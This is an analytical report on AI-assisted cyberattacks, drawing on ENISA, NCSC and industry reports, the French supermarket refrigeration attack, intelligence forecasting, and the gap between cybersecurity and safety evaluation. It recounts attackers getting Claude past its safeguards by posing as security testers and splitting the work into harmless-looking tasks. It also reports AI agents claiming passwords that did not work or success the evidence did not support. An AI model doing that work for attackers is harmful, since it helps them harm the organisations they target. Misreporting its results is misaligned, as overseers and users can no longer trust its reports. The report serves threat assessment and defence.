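In the analysis step, ENISA staff look for trends, consider other explanations and check for evidence that doesn't fit. The agency currently relies on expert judgement and structured techniques for reducing bias, so its conclusions involve more judgement than readers may assume from its percentages. After a review, it publishes the report and uses readers' comments to improve the next one.

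The grades help analysts decide whether to believe a report, but they can't reveal an attack that nobody reported.

### Common attacks and harmful attacks

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Hacktivists, who attack for political causes, were responsible for 79% of them. Denial-of-service attacks, often against the websites of ministries and town councils, made up 76.7% of all incidents, and hacktivists carried out most of these attacks.

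Few of these attacks achieved much. The most active group, the pro-Russian NoName057(16), caused almost no confirmed outages. Even the two groups that seemed slightly more disruptive slowed or interrupted a website in only about 1.5% of their attacks.

Ransomware was much rarer but did more damage. Cybercrime accounted for 13.4% of incidents and ransomware for 81.1% of cybercrime, so ransomware was involved in about 11% of all incidents. Boutemeur and colleagues consider ransomware that encrypts files the most directly harmful criminal threat. Attacks on two German healthcare organisations, for instance, led to medical procedures being postponed. Ranking threats by number alone would put an attack on a council's website, which residents may not notice, above one that delays treatment.

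Phishing and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities led to similar numbers of known intrusions, about 16 and 15 respectively out of every 100 cases. Phishing was more common, at about 60% of cases compared with 21.3%, but only 27% of phishing cases led to a known intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of vulnerability cases. Phishing may still be the bigger problem, because the analysts could not establish what happened in the other 73% of phishing cases.

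Other organisations get very different results. Sophos cites figures from the security firm Mandiant, which found that only 6% of intrusions began with email phishing and 11% with voice phishing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Verizon's annual report ranks vulnerabilities first, at 31% of breaches. Much of the difference is probably due to what each organisation counts. ENISA's phishing category includes phone calls and malicious advertisements, as well as cases with no known intrusion.

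Estimates of espionage differ too. Espionage made up 7.2% of the activity in ENISA's data. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers threats to the EU's own institutions, espionage and preparation for later attacks together made up 38%. The higher share is unsurprising because foreign governments have more reason to spy on EU institutions than on a typical company. CERT-EU's figures are therefore more useful to a diplomatic service than to a supermarket chain, which would learn more about its own risks from ENISA's.

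### What AI did in known attacks

ENISA's 2025 data end before the best-documented AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

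The attackers told the model, Claude, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, which included looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but those minutes included the decision to go ahead with the break-in. The percentage is therefore a better measure of how much labour AI saved than of who was in control.

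Claude also slowed the attackers by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work and by presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic thinks attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways, but it can see only how they use Claude. Anthropic does not explain how it identified the group as Chinese, so the attribution is hard for outsiders to check.

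The two cases from 2026 that GAO describes come from industry reports it does not name, but the details closely match investigations by Amazon and Sophos. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a Russian-speaking criminal got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic into and out of an organisation's network. AI helped the criminal exploit weak passwords on a large scale, on login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and Amazon saw no use of a software flaw.

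In GAO's other case, which it dates to June, criminals used AI to develop malicious software. Sophos found what appears to be the same operation in May, on a device inside a customer's network. About 12 AI agents wrote programs and tested them against several security products, producing nearly 80 modules. Sophos estimates that the agents reduced weeks of work to days. The agents recorded near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos found the evidence did not fully support this. It found no sign of AI inside the malicious software that the attacker used on victims. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

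AI did more of the work in an attack called JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig uncovered. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the AI agent running this ransomware attack rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. However, the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, which might leave the criminal unpaid, and it encrypted the victim's data in a way that meant the files could not be recovered.

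Accounts of the Chinese campaign, the malware workshop and JadePuffer all describe AI producing made-up or exaggerated results. These errors limited what the attackers could safely leave to AI, although newer models may make fewer of them.

Anthropic has since published more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, and that Anthropic concluded AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

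The way the cases were selected weakens that conclusion. Anthropic said that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Such a report is much more likely to include a lone criminal who achieves something impressive than one who asks for help and achieves nothing. The cases are therefore good evidence of what some criminals can now do, but they don't reliably show what most criminals do.

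### The rise since September 2026

In November, the NCSC warned that attackers were using AI agents designed for penetration testing, in which defenders try to break into their own systems. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC had recorded several such attacks since September, and some of the agents became freely available this year. The agents typically search for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords.

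Folha de Pernambuco adds that the attackers combine these programs with cheap open models or buy access to AI from illegal resellers. Developers can't monitor open models that run privately, so if attackers shift to them, developers' reports could show less misuse even as attacks increase.

Companies in Japan reported 212 leaks caused by cyberattacks in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, a report by the news agency Jiji Press. They reported 830 in the first 16 days of October, an average of about 52 a day, compared with about 10 a day in September.

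Incident totals depend on which reports are counted. The Japanese commission received 1,256 reports of cyberattacks in all of fiscal 2025, and 2,094 between 1 April and 16 October 2026. But it received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. Many of these involved hospitals and pharmacies that gave documents to the wrong people, or companies that sent credit cards to the wrong address. Comparing the breach total with the 2026 cyberattack figure would wrongly suggest that the problem had shrunk.

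Reports can also outnumber attacks, because many customers of one cloud provider may each have to file a report if criminals break into it. A private research institute counted 193 incidents in Japan in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The private and official counts both rose sharply, so the surge is very likely real, but its size is less certain.

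The role of AI is even less certain. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools. AI is a plausible cause, and the timing fits the NCSC's account, but the published totals do not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks.

### The refrigeration attacks

The October attack on French supermarkets shows how uncertain basic facts can be in the first days after an incident. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that France's economy minister told parliament the attack had affected about 700 food distribution centres and, on initial estimates, about 500 stores. Retailers' figures support the number of stores. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* lists at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U stores and 80 Carrefour supermarkets.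 Monoprix said 5% of its roughly 490 stores were affected, which brings the total to just over 500.

Accounts of the damage also differed. Prosecutors said the attack had started fires, but the company that owns Intermarché had received no reports of fires at its stores, although some had smoke from overheating equipment, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. Both statements could be true, since other chains were also affected.

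The attackers triggered the defrost function, which normally melts ice inside a freezer, and left it running. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that the security firm Claroty had disclosed flaws in a related Danfoss controller two months earlier. Danfoss had released a fix, but apparently not for the older version it no longer supported. Investigators had not confirmed which weakness the attackers used, and controllers from other manufacturers were also targets.

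An analyst at the security firm Sekoia said the attack had also affected Spain, Portugal, Poland, Germany and Belgium, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack hits hundreds of supermarkets in France*. In the Netherlands, the supermarket chain Albert Heijn shut down systems at several distribution centres after an attempted attack, but its owner saw no reason to link this to the attack in France.

In the first days after the French attack, officials and the manufacturer disclosed no evidence that AI was involved. The attack may not have needed it. A French security engineer told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", Yeni Şafak reports. The head of the NCSC cited the attack in a speech that warned of AI attacks on infrastructure, but he used it to show how easily attackers can reach civilian equipment, which they can do with or without AI.

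### What the records miss

Many attacks never enter the records, or enter them late. Boutemeur and colleagues found that companies had acknowledged few of the ransomware attacks that gangs claimed against them, probably because some claims were false and some victims said nothing. Espionage takes longest to surface, with reports typically appearing between six months and more than four years afterwards, so ENISA's 7.2% figure for espionage will probably prove too low. Reports can also rise because researchers are paying more attention to a topic, even if attacks have not increased.

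Agency totals are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. In the year to August 2026, the number fell to 80, although AI models had become much better at hacking. The totals alone don't show whether defences improved, attackers chose different targets, or the NCSC classified cases differently.

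Attributing an attack is difficult because attackers imitate one another. Boutemeur and colleagues describe state groups that pose as hacktivists, criminals who use the name of a more famous gang, and a Russian group that took over another group's servers. ENISA relies on attributions by national authorities and trusted security firms. Britain and EU countries have blamed Russia's FSB security service for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A joint attribution by several governments deserves more weight than one from a single company, but the intelligence behind it may never become public.

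Commercial interests can affect which figures spread. ENISA's 2025 report includes the claim that more than 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. The figure comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. The report's summary omits this source and applies the figure to all "social engineering activity" observed worldwide, a much broader category that includes deceptive phone calls.

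Sophos warns that AI use can also be underestimated. It could establish how AI was used in the malware workshop only because the attacker had left the tools on a device it could examine. AI leaves no trace in many attacks, so Sophos believes that attackers use it more than any security firm can prove. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more, and Sophos has little reason to give a low estimate because it sells defences.

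The most serious gap for risk models is that failed attacks are not counted. A model such as FAIR needs the number of attempts, but most incidents are recorded only after an attack succeeds. The Chinese campaign is a rare exception, because Anthropic could see roughly how many organisations the attackers had targeted. The success rate was about 10% if the "handful" of break-ins was three, and about 20% if it was six. That range applies only to a well-funded group using a particular AI model in 2025. Developers could publish similar figures for ordinary criminals, including those who gave up, which would be more useful to risk assessors than another remarkable case.

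Outages can be mistaken for attacks, which adds false incidents to the record. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly, since organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs.

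## Judgements by national security agencies

Public records leave out many attacks, and laboratory tests can't show who intends to attack. National security agencies can fill some of these gaps. The NCSC, for instance, is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications, and it helps victims investigate attacks they never make public. Agencies usually publish their conclusions as key judgements, short statements of what their analysts believe and how likely they think it is.

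### From sources to a key judgement

In a hypothetical case, analysts want to know whether a ransomware gang will use AI to attack hospitals. In an intercepted conversation, two gang members discuss an AI tool, which is evidence of intent. A security firm has found part of the tool on a victim's computer, which is evidence of capability. Published tests suggest that the model behind the tool can navigate an ordinary office network. However, the gang members may be boasting, the firm may overstate the threat because it sells protection against such tools, and the tests used an undefended network.

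The analysts grade the sources, much as ENISA's staff do, and check whether the sources are independent of each other. If the gang members were only repeating what they had read on the firm's website, they and the website count as one source. The analysts also consider other explanations, such as that the gang wants the tool only for writing emails. Colleagues who did not work on the draft then look for mistakes. The result might be a judgement such as "the gang is likely to use AI against a hospital within a year".

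Before a national security agency publishes an assessment, it removes anything that could expose a source, so readers see its conclusions without supporting evidence such as intercepted conversations. Tech Monitor reported that when the British minister Pat McFadden presented the NCSC's May 2025 assessment of AI, he said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The published text gives no evidence for individual judgements.

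ENISA was more open about how it wrote its July 2026 paper on frontier AI, which includes a history of the drafts. Staff shared an early version with national crisis officials and incident response teams within days, revised it twice after comments, and then took it to the management board (ENISA, 2026). Consultation on this scale catches errors, but it also gives national authorities a chance to soften statements they dislike.

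### The probability yardstick

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

British agencies try to avoid this confusion with a probability yardstick, a fixed scale that ties each term to a range of probabilities. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for intelligence analysts across the UK government. The NCSC uses the scale for every judgement and prediction in its assessments.

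| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

Some of the terms stand for higher probabilities than they would in conversation. A person who calls rain "a realistic possibility" may mean a 10% chance, but on the yardstick the phrase means close to even odds. Events judged "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. There are gaps between the ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 77% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely".

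A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a probability is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A football fan might also give a team a 50% chance of beating another when both are unfamiliar, but with low confidence, because news of one injury could change the estimate. A minister can use the confidence level to judge whether waiting for more intelligence is worthwhile. The NCSC's public assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 include probabilities but no confidence levels, so readers can't tell which judgements rest on thin evidence.

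### Three assessments of AI

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or other information. Unskilled attackers would gain the most from this help, because AI could write convincing messages without spelling mistakes. The NCSC expected AI to give minimal help at best with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a network. It left out attacks on AI systems themselves. It also assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and said this assumption needed regular review.

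By May 2025, the NCSC had shifted its emphasis from deceptive emails to software vulnerabilities. It judged it highly likely that the most significant development to 2027 would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit these vulnerabilities. It also added attacks on AI systems to the assessment and warned that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55–75% chance on the NCSC's probability scale.

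The NCSC also became less hopeful about defence. In its 2024 annual review, it said AI would help defenders more than attackers, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*. About six months later, it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and expected a "digital divide" between well-protected systems and the rest.

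The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. The NCSC published it on 3 November alongside its annual review (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*). The annual review contains the forecasts that attracted the most attention.

| Date | Judgement | Term | Can anyone check it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Partly |
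| January 2024 | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and money will use AI in sophisticated ways | Highly likely | Yes |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Yes |
| May 2025 | AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain | Yes |
| May 2025 | AI will make attacks more numerous and harmful by improving old methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | So far |
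| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Partly |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No |
| November 2026 | AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet |

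### Checking the judgements against events

The increase in attacks that the NCSC called almost certain in 2024 is hard to confirm. The agency's count of nationally significant attacks more than doubled in the year to August 2025 and then fell sharply. Attacks in the second most serious category, "highly significant", rose by 50% to 18 in the year to August 2025. Officials attributed that rise to ransomware and Britain's growing dependence on digital systems, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). AI may have contributed to the ransomware, but the totals don't show how much.

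In 2024 the NCSC suggested that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This test is too weak, because attacks can also increase when a war starts or when more companies connect old equipment to the internet.

The judgement about sophisticated uses held up better, though the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. The best-documented case of the period was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The NCSC had expected good training data to be crucial, but this group used a commercial model that someone else had trained. The NCSC had allowed for this by judging it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. No public record contradicts its view that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

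The low estimate for lateral movement was out of date three months after the two-year period ended. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network of about 20 computers without human help.

Events support the 2025 judgement that attackers would exploit disclosed flaws faster, but the published figures should be treated with caution. In July 2026 ENISA wrote that attackers can weaponise a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, compared with "days" in the NCSC's assessment. ENISA took the figure from an article about industry research, and security companies benefit from alarming numbers. The figure is also for the fastest case rather than the typical one.

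The NCSC also seems to have been right that AI would mostly improve existing methods. None of the uses of AI that it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The NCSC is assessing its own forecast here, although Amazon and Sophos also described familiar methods in the cases they investigated.

One judgement was that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. By late 2026, AISI had built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's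 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Whether this proves the NCSC wrong depends on whether "development" means that the ability exists or that criminals or spies have built such an attack and used it. The result on a simulated company network is strong evidence that the ability exists, but no public case clearly shows such an attack being used. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, pointed out that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The NCSC gave an automated attack a probability of 25–35%, so its forecast would not have been unreasonable even if one happened tomorrow.

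The judgement about critical systems is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it applies only if defences lag, nobody has defined how to measure vulnerability, and a probability of just under 50% is compatible with either outcome. Many of the firmer judgements are vague too. Five of the seven probability terms in the six key judgements of May 2025 are "almost certainly". One of the five applies to the claim that keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to cyber resilience, which hardly anyone would dispute.

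### The forecast for 2028

In the November 2026 review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). This claim is more specific than most of the earlier ones because it gives a method, a type of attack, a type of target and a date. It covers attempts whether or not they succeed, so an attack that a hospital blocks within minutes would count.

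The wording is still ambiguous. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that consults an AI model during the attack, or one that criminals wrote with AI's help. The malware workshop that Sophos found produced programs that contained no AI, so they would count only under the second, broader meaning. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

A recent attack shows why these definitions matter. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some online services, and later confirmed a cyberattack. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not named the tools or finished its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Britain officially classes government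 as a critical infrastructure sector, so a similar attack with a ransom demand might fulfil the forecast. No published evidence has yet shown that this attack involved ransomware or AI-powered malware.

Some people think the forecast is too cautious. Anthony Young, who runs the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that two years "feels generous" because AI already finds flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. Bridewell sells security to infrastructure operators, so Young has a commercial interest in saying this, but the Zero Energy result also supports his view.

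### Old weaknesses or new ones

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that AI mainly exposes weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, such as systems that are no longer supported and services bought on price alone, which he calls doing "tech on the cheap". He warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can find and exploit old flaws on a much larger scale, rather than because it has invented new attacks.

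The NCSC's case files support him. The Next Web reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent phishing messages, logged in with genuine accounts or misused remote access services. The French refrigeration attack also fits, since most of the affected equipment was old.

Horne's argument fits recorded attacks better than the latest tests. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a company isn't tolerating a flaw if nobody has discovered it. There may soon be a great many such flaws. One organisation told ENISA that about 80 of its flaws received official vulnerability numbers in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. Once it began using frontier AI tools, the figure rose to about 500 a day. This is only one unnamed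 organisation, but if others see anything similar, replacing old equipment will solve only part of the problem.

A company can still limit the damage from an unknown flaw by taking precautions Horne would recommend anyway, such as disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet. The supermarket chain with the AI agent would keep its freezer controllers off any network an outsider can reach.

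### The Five Eyes and ENISA

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber agencies issued a joint call to action, which the NCSC published as *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They told leaders of organisations that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

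ENISA's paper, published the following month, says the time defenders have to act has collapsed. In many organisations, a committee has to approve changes to important software, and ENISA thinks this may take too long when an attacker needs only minutes. Automatic repairs would be faster, but a bad one could shut down the system it was meant to protect. ENISA also worries that people will not be able to check the large number of AI-written vulnerability reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their reporting scheme in January 2026 because they couldn't keep up, although ENISA says the quality of such reports has since improved.

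ENISA's clearest forecast is that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may match frontier models within nine to 12 months of July 2026, or between April and July 2027. It cites a blog by a company that sells AI security tools. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, which suggests an earlier date, at least for some skills. But the gap depends on the test, and ENISA doesn't name one.

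The date matters because some attackers already rely on open models. The NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

All three sources agree that AI makes attacks faster and that basic security still matters. Their timescales differ but are compatible, because they serve different purposes. The Five Eyes group, which includes the NCSC, speaks of months to tell company directors how soon to act. The NCSC separately forecasts one particular kind of attack by 2028, and that attack could easily happen within months.

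The agencies differ more in how precisely they write. The NCSC's terms for likelihood correspond to numbers, whereas ENISA uses "may" and "expected" without a scale, and the Five Eyes sentence gives neither a probability nor an event that would prove it wrong. A regulator will learn more from the NCSC about how likely a threat is, but ENISA's paper is more useful for deciding how to respond, since much of it consists of recommendations.

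### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Researchers can rarely check intelligence forecasts because most are secret. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. They compared each forecast's probability with what happened.

They measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if events that analysts call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is good if analysts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster in a city where it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would have no discrimination, so they would be useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

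The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and results were better on easy questions than on hard ones. When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were usually underconfident, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Their probabilities were too close to the middle of the scale, so events they considered probable happened more often than they had predicted.

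If British analysts behave like those Mandel and Barnes studied, the chance of an AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 may be above 90%. It is far from certain that they do, because the study covered one team that wrote mostly about politics and conflict, and Barnes had been its director. Past experience is a good guide to political stability, since a government that was stable last year is usually stable this year, but AI has changed so fast that experience from 2024 was already misleading by 2026.

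Access to secret information does not guarantee the best forecast. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared American intelligence reports with a market in which cleared government staff traded on the same questions, and found the market more accurate. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to tell, because the reports often gave no numerical probabilities and the researchers had relied on readers to infer them. The dispute supports the use of a probability yardstick, since nobody can properly score a forecast without knowing what probability its author meant.

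The NCSC's ransomware forecast could be graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "highly likely" means 85%, the NCSC will score 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% will score 0.25 either way. A single score would reveal little, but scoring 50 judgements would show whether the agency's terms match the probabilities the yardstick gives them.

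### How far to rely on the agencies

The strongest reason to rely on agencies is that they know things other people don't. For example, the NCSC says it is highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure. A security firm can study Chinese malware, but it would struggle to find out what Chinese officials want. Tests and vulnerability scores do not measure intent.

Outsiders can't check such a claim, and agencies have been badly wrong before. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on secret intelligence. An official review led by Lord Butler found in 2004 that the dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The government created the PHIA post in response. A yardstick makes such warnings harder to leave out because the uncertainty is part of the sentence. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee,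 which oversees GCHQ, can also see secret material. These safeguards make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but they don't help an AI developer find out why the NCSC reached a particular conclusion.

The common scale also helps, but only if people repeat its terms correctly. In May 2025 the NCSC said that AI tools would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. Tech Monitor wrote "likely", which lowers the probability from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%. techUK likewise wrote that the "highly likely" ransomware attack of 2026 "will likely" happen. Speeches by agency heads often use no scale at all. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that in December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told an audience in Doha to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption". A regulator should therefore work from the published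 judgement instead of a speech or a news report.

Agencies also have an interest in reporting a larger threat, because it justifies a larger budget. Ten days before the NCSC's November review, the government had announced new money for cyber defence, including a centre that the NCSC will run. ENISA wrote in its July paper that its own capacity may need reinforcement. This does not show that either agency exaggerated, and two statements suggest that the aim was not only to frighten people. The NCSC reported far fewer nationally significant attacks in 2026 than in the previous year, and Haigh warned against reading too much into the Zero Energy result.

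Vagueness is the easiest problem to fix, because an agency can define an outcome without revealing a source. The NCSC could say that its ransomware forecast will count as correct if, by 31 December 2028, criminals have used malware that queries an AI model in an attack on a British infrastructure operator, whether or not the attack succeeds. It could then publish whether that forecast and its forecasts for 2025 and 2027 were correct.

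## Where cybersecurity evaluation and safety evaluation differ

A security agency can tell an AI developer who is likely to attack and how, but not how the developer's model will behave when nobody is attacking it. That behaviour is a matter of safety rather than security, in Khlaaf's sense of safety as protecting the surroundings from the system.

The supermarket chain's AI agent needs both kinds of protection. A security team would ask whether a stranger could trick the agent into warming the freezers. A safety team would look for any way the food could spoil, including by the agent following the chain's instructions exactly. If the chain tells it to cut the electricity bill, the agent might let the freezers warm up a little every night. Customers may then fall ill even though nobody has attacked the agent and no part of it has broken.

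For this reason, Khlaaf objects to AI researchers who equate safety with "alignment", which means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to. In her view, those goals are requirements like any others, and safety engineers have to look for the harm a system could do while meeting them.

### Why threat modelling does not measure harm

Threat modelling starts from the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it covers harm to outsiders only if a breach of one of these causes it. Suppose a bank's AI model turns down loan applicants from one part of town more often than equally reliable applicants from elsewhere. The bank's data are private, nobody has tampered with them and the service never goes down. An analyst could work through all the STRIDE questions without noticing the problem.

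Some researchers have proposed paying people to find harmful behaviour in AI and ranking the harms with a security scoring method such as DREAD. Khlaaf replies that DREAD and CVSS rate vulnerabilities rather than threats to the design as a whole, and that their scores are subjective even in cybersecurity.

AI developers have also borrowed terms from cybersecurity and changed their meaning, which causes confusion. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and how well it responds. In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary or stress testing. It is useful, but a customer who hears it called red teaming may wrongly conclude that someone has tested the company's defences.

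Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as one part of a safety assessment. An attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm, so she treats threats as one kind of hazard, to be assessed along with accidents and bad design.

Safety engineers' traditional methods also need to change. The maker of a freezer compressor can count how often compressors fail and estimate the chance that one will fail this year. Software failures are less random, because a mistake in a program causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. AI adds a further difficulty, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they can't work out its behaviour from the design.

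Khlaaf's solution is to define an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars that means the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The chain might specify that its agent reads emails only from listed suppliers, keeps frozen food between −25°C and −18°C and refers everything else to a manager. Assessors would then examine the agent's uses, users, attack surface and assets for hazards within those limits. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

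This method is better at finding hazards than at estimating how likely they are. Khlaaf leaves likelihood to techniques that researchers still have to develop, so an assessor who follows her advice will get a more complete list of hazards than STRIDE provides, but will still need a way to rank them.

### How the two compare

The table shows common practice, though there are exceptions to every row.

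| | Cybersecurity evaluation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | The system and its information | People, property and the world around the system |
| Is there an adversary? | Yes | Sometimes; accidents and the system's own behaviour also count |
| What is tested? | Usually a product or a whole deployment | Often the model alone |
| What counts as passing? | Testers cannot break in, and no serious known weakness remains | The remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use |
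| Who tests? | The owner's security staff, hired testers and independent researchers | The developer, government institutes and nonprofits |
| What is published? | Details of a flaw, usually after its repair | Results and explanations, often with confidential parts removed |
| How is a fault mended? | A patch, new passwords or disconnection | Retraining, filters, restricted access or withdrawal |

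The term "cyber evaluation" can be confusing. AI developers use it for tests of how well a model attacks other computers, but these are safety evaluations, because they measure what the model could do to the world. A test of whether an outsider can hijack the model is a cybersecurity evaluation. The supermarket chain has no use for an agent's hacking ability, but it does want the agent to be hard to hijack.

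Security testers usually examine a whole deployment because an attacker will use any way in, including deceiving staff. Developers often test a frontier model for safety before anyone has decided what to connect it to, although those connections largely determine the harm it can do. Jackson and colleagues therefore apply risk modelling to the whole AI system, including its tools and the software around it.

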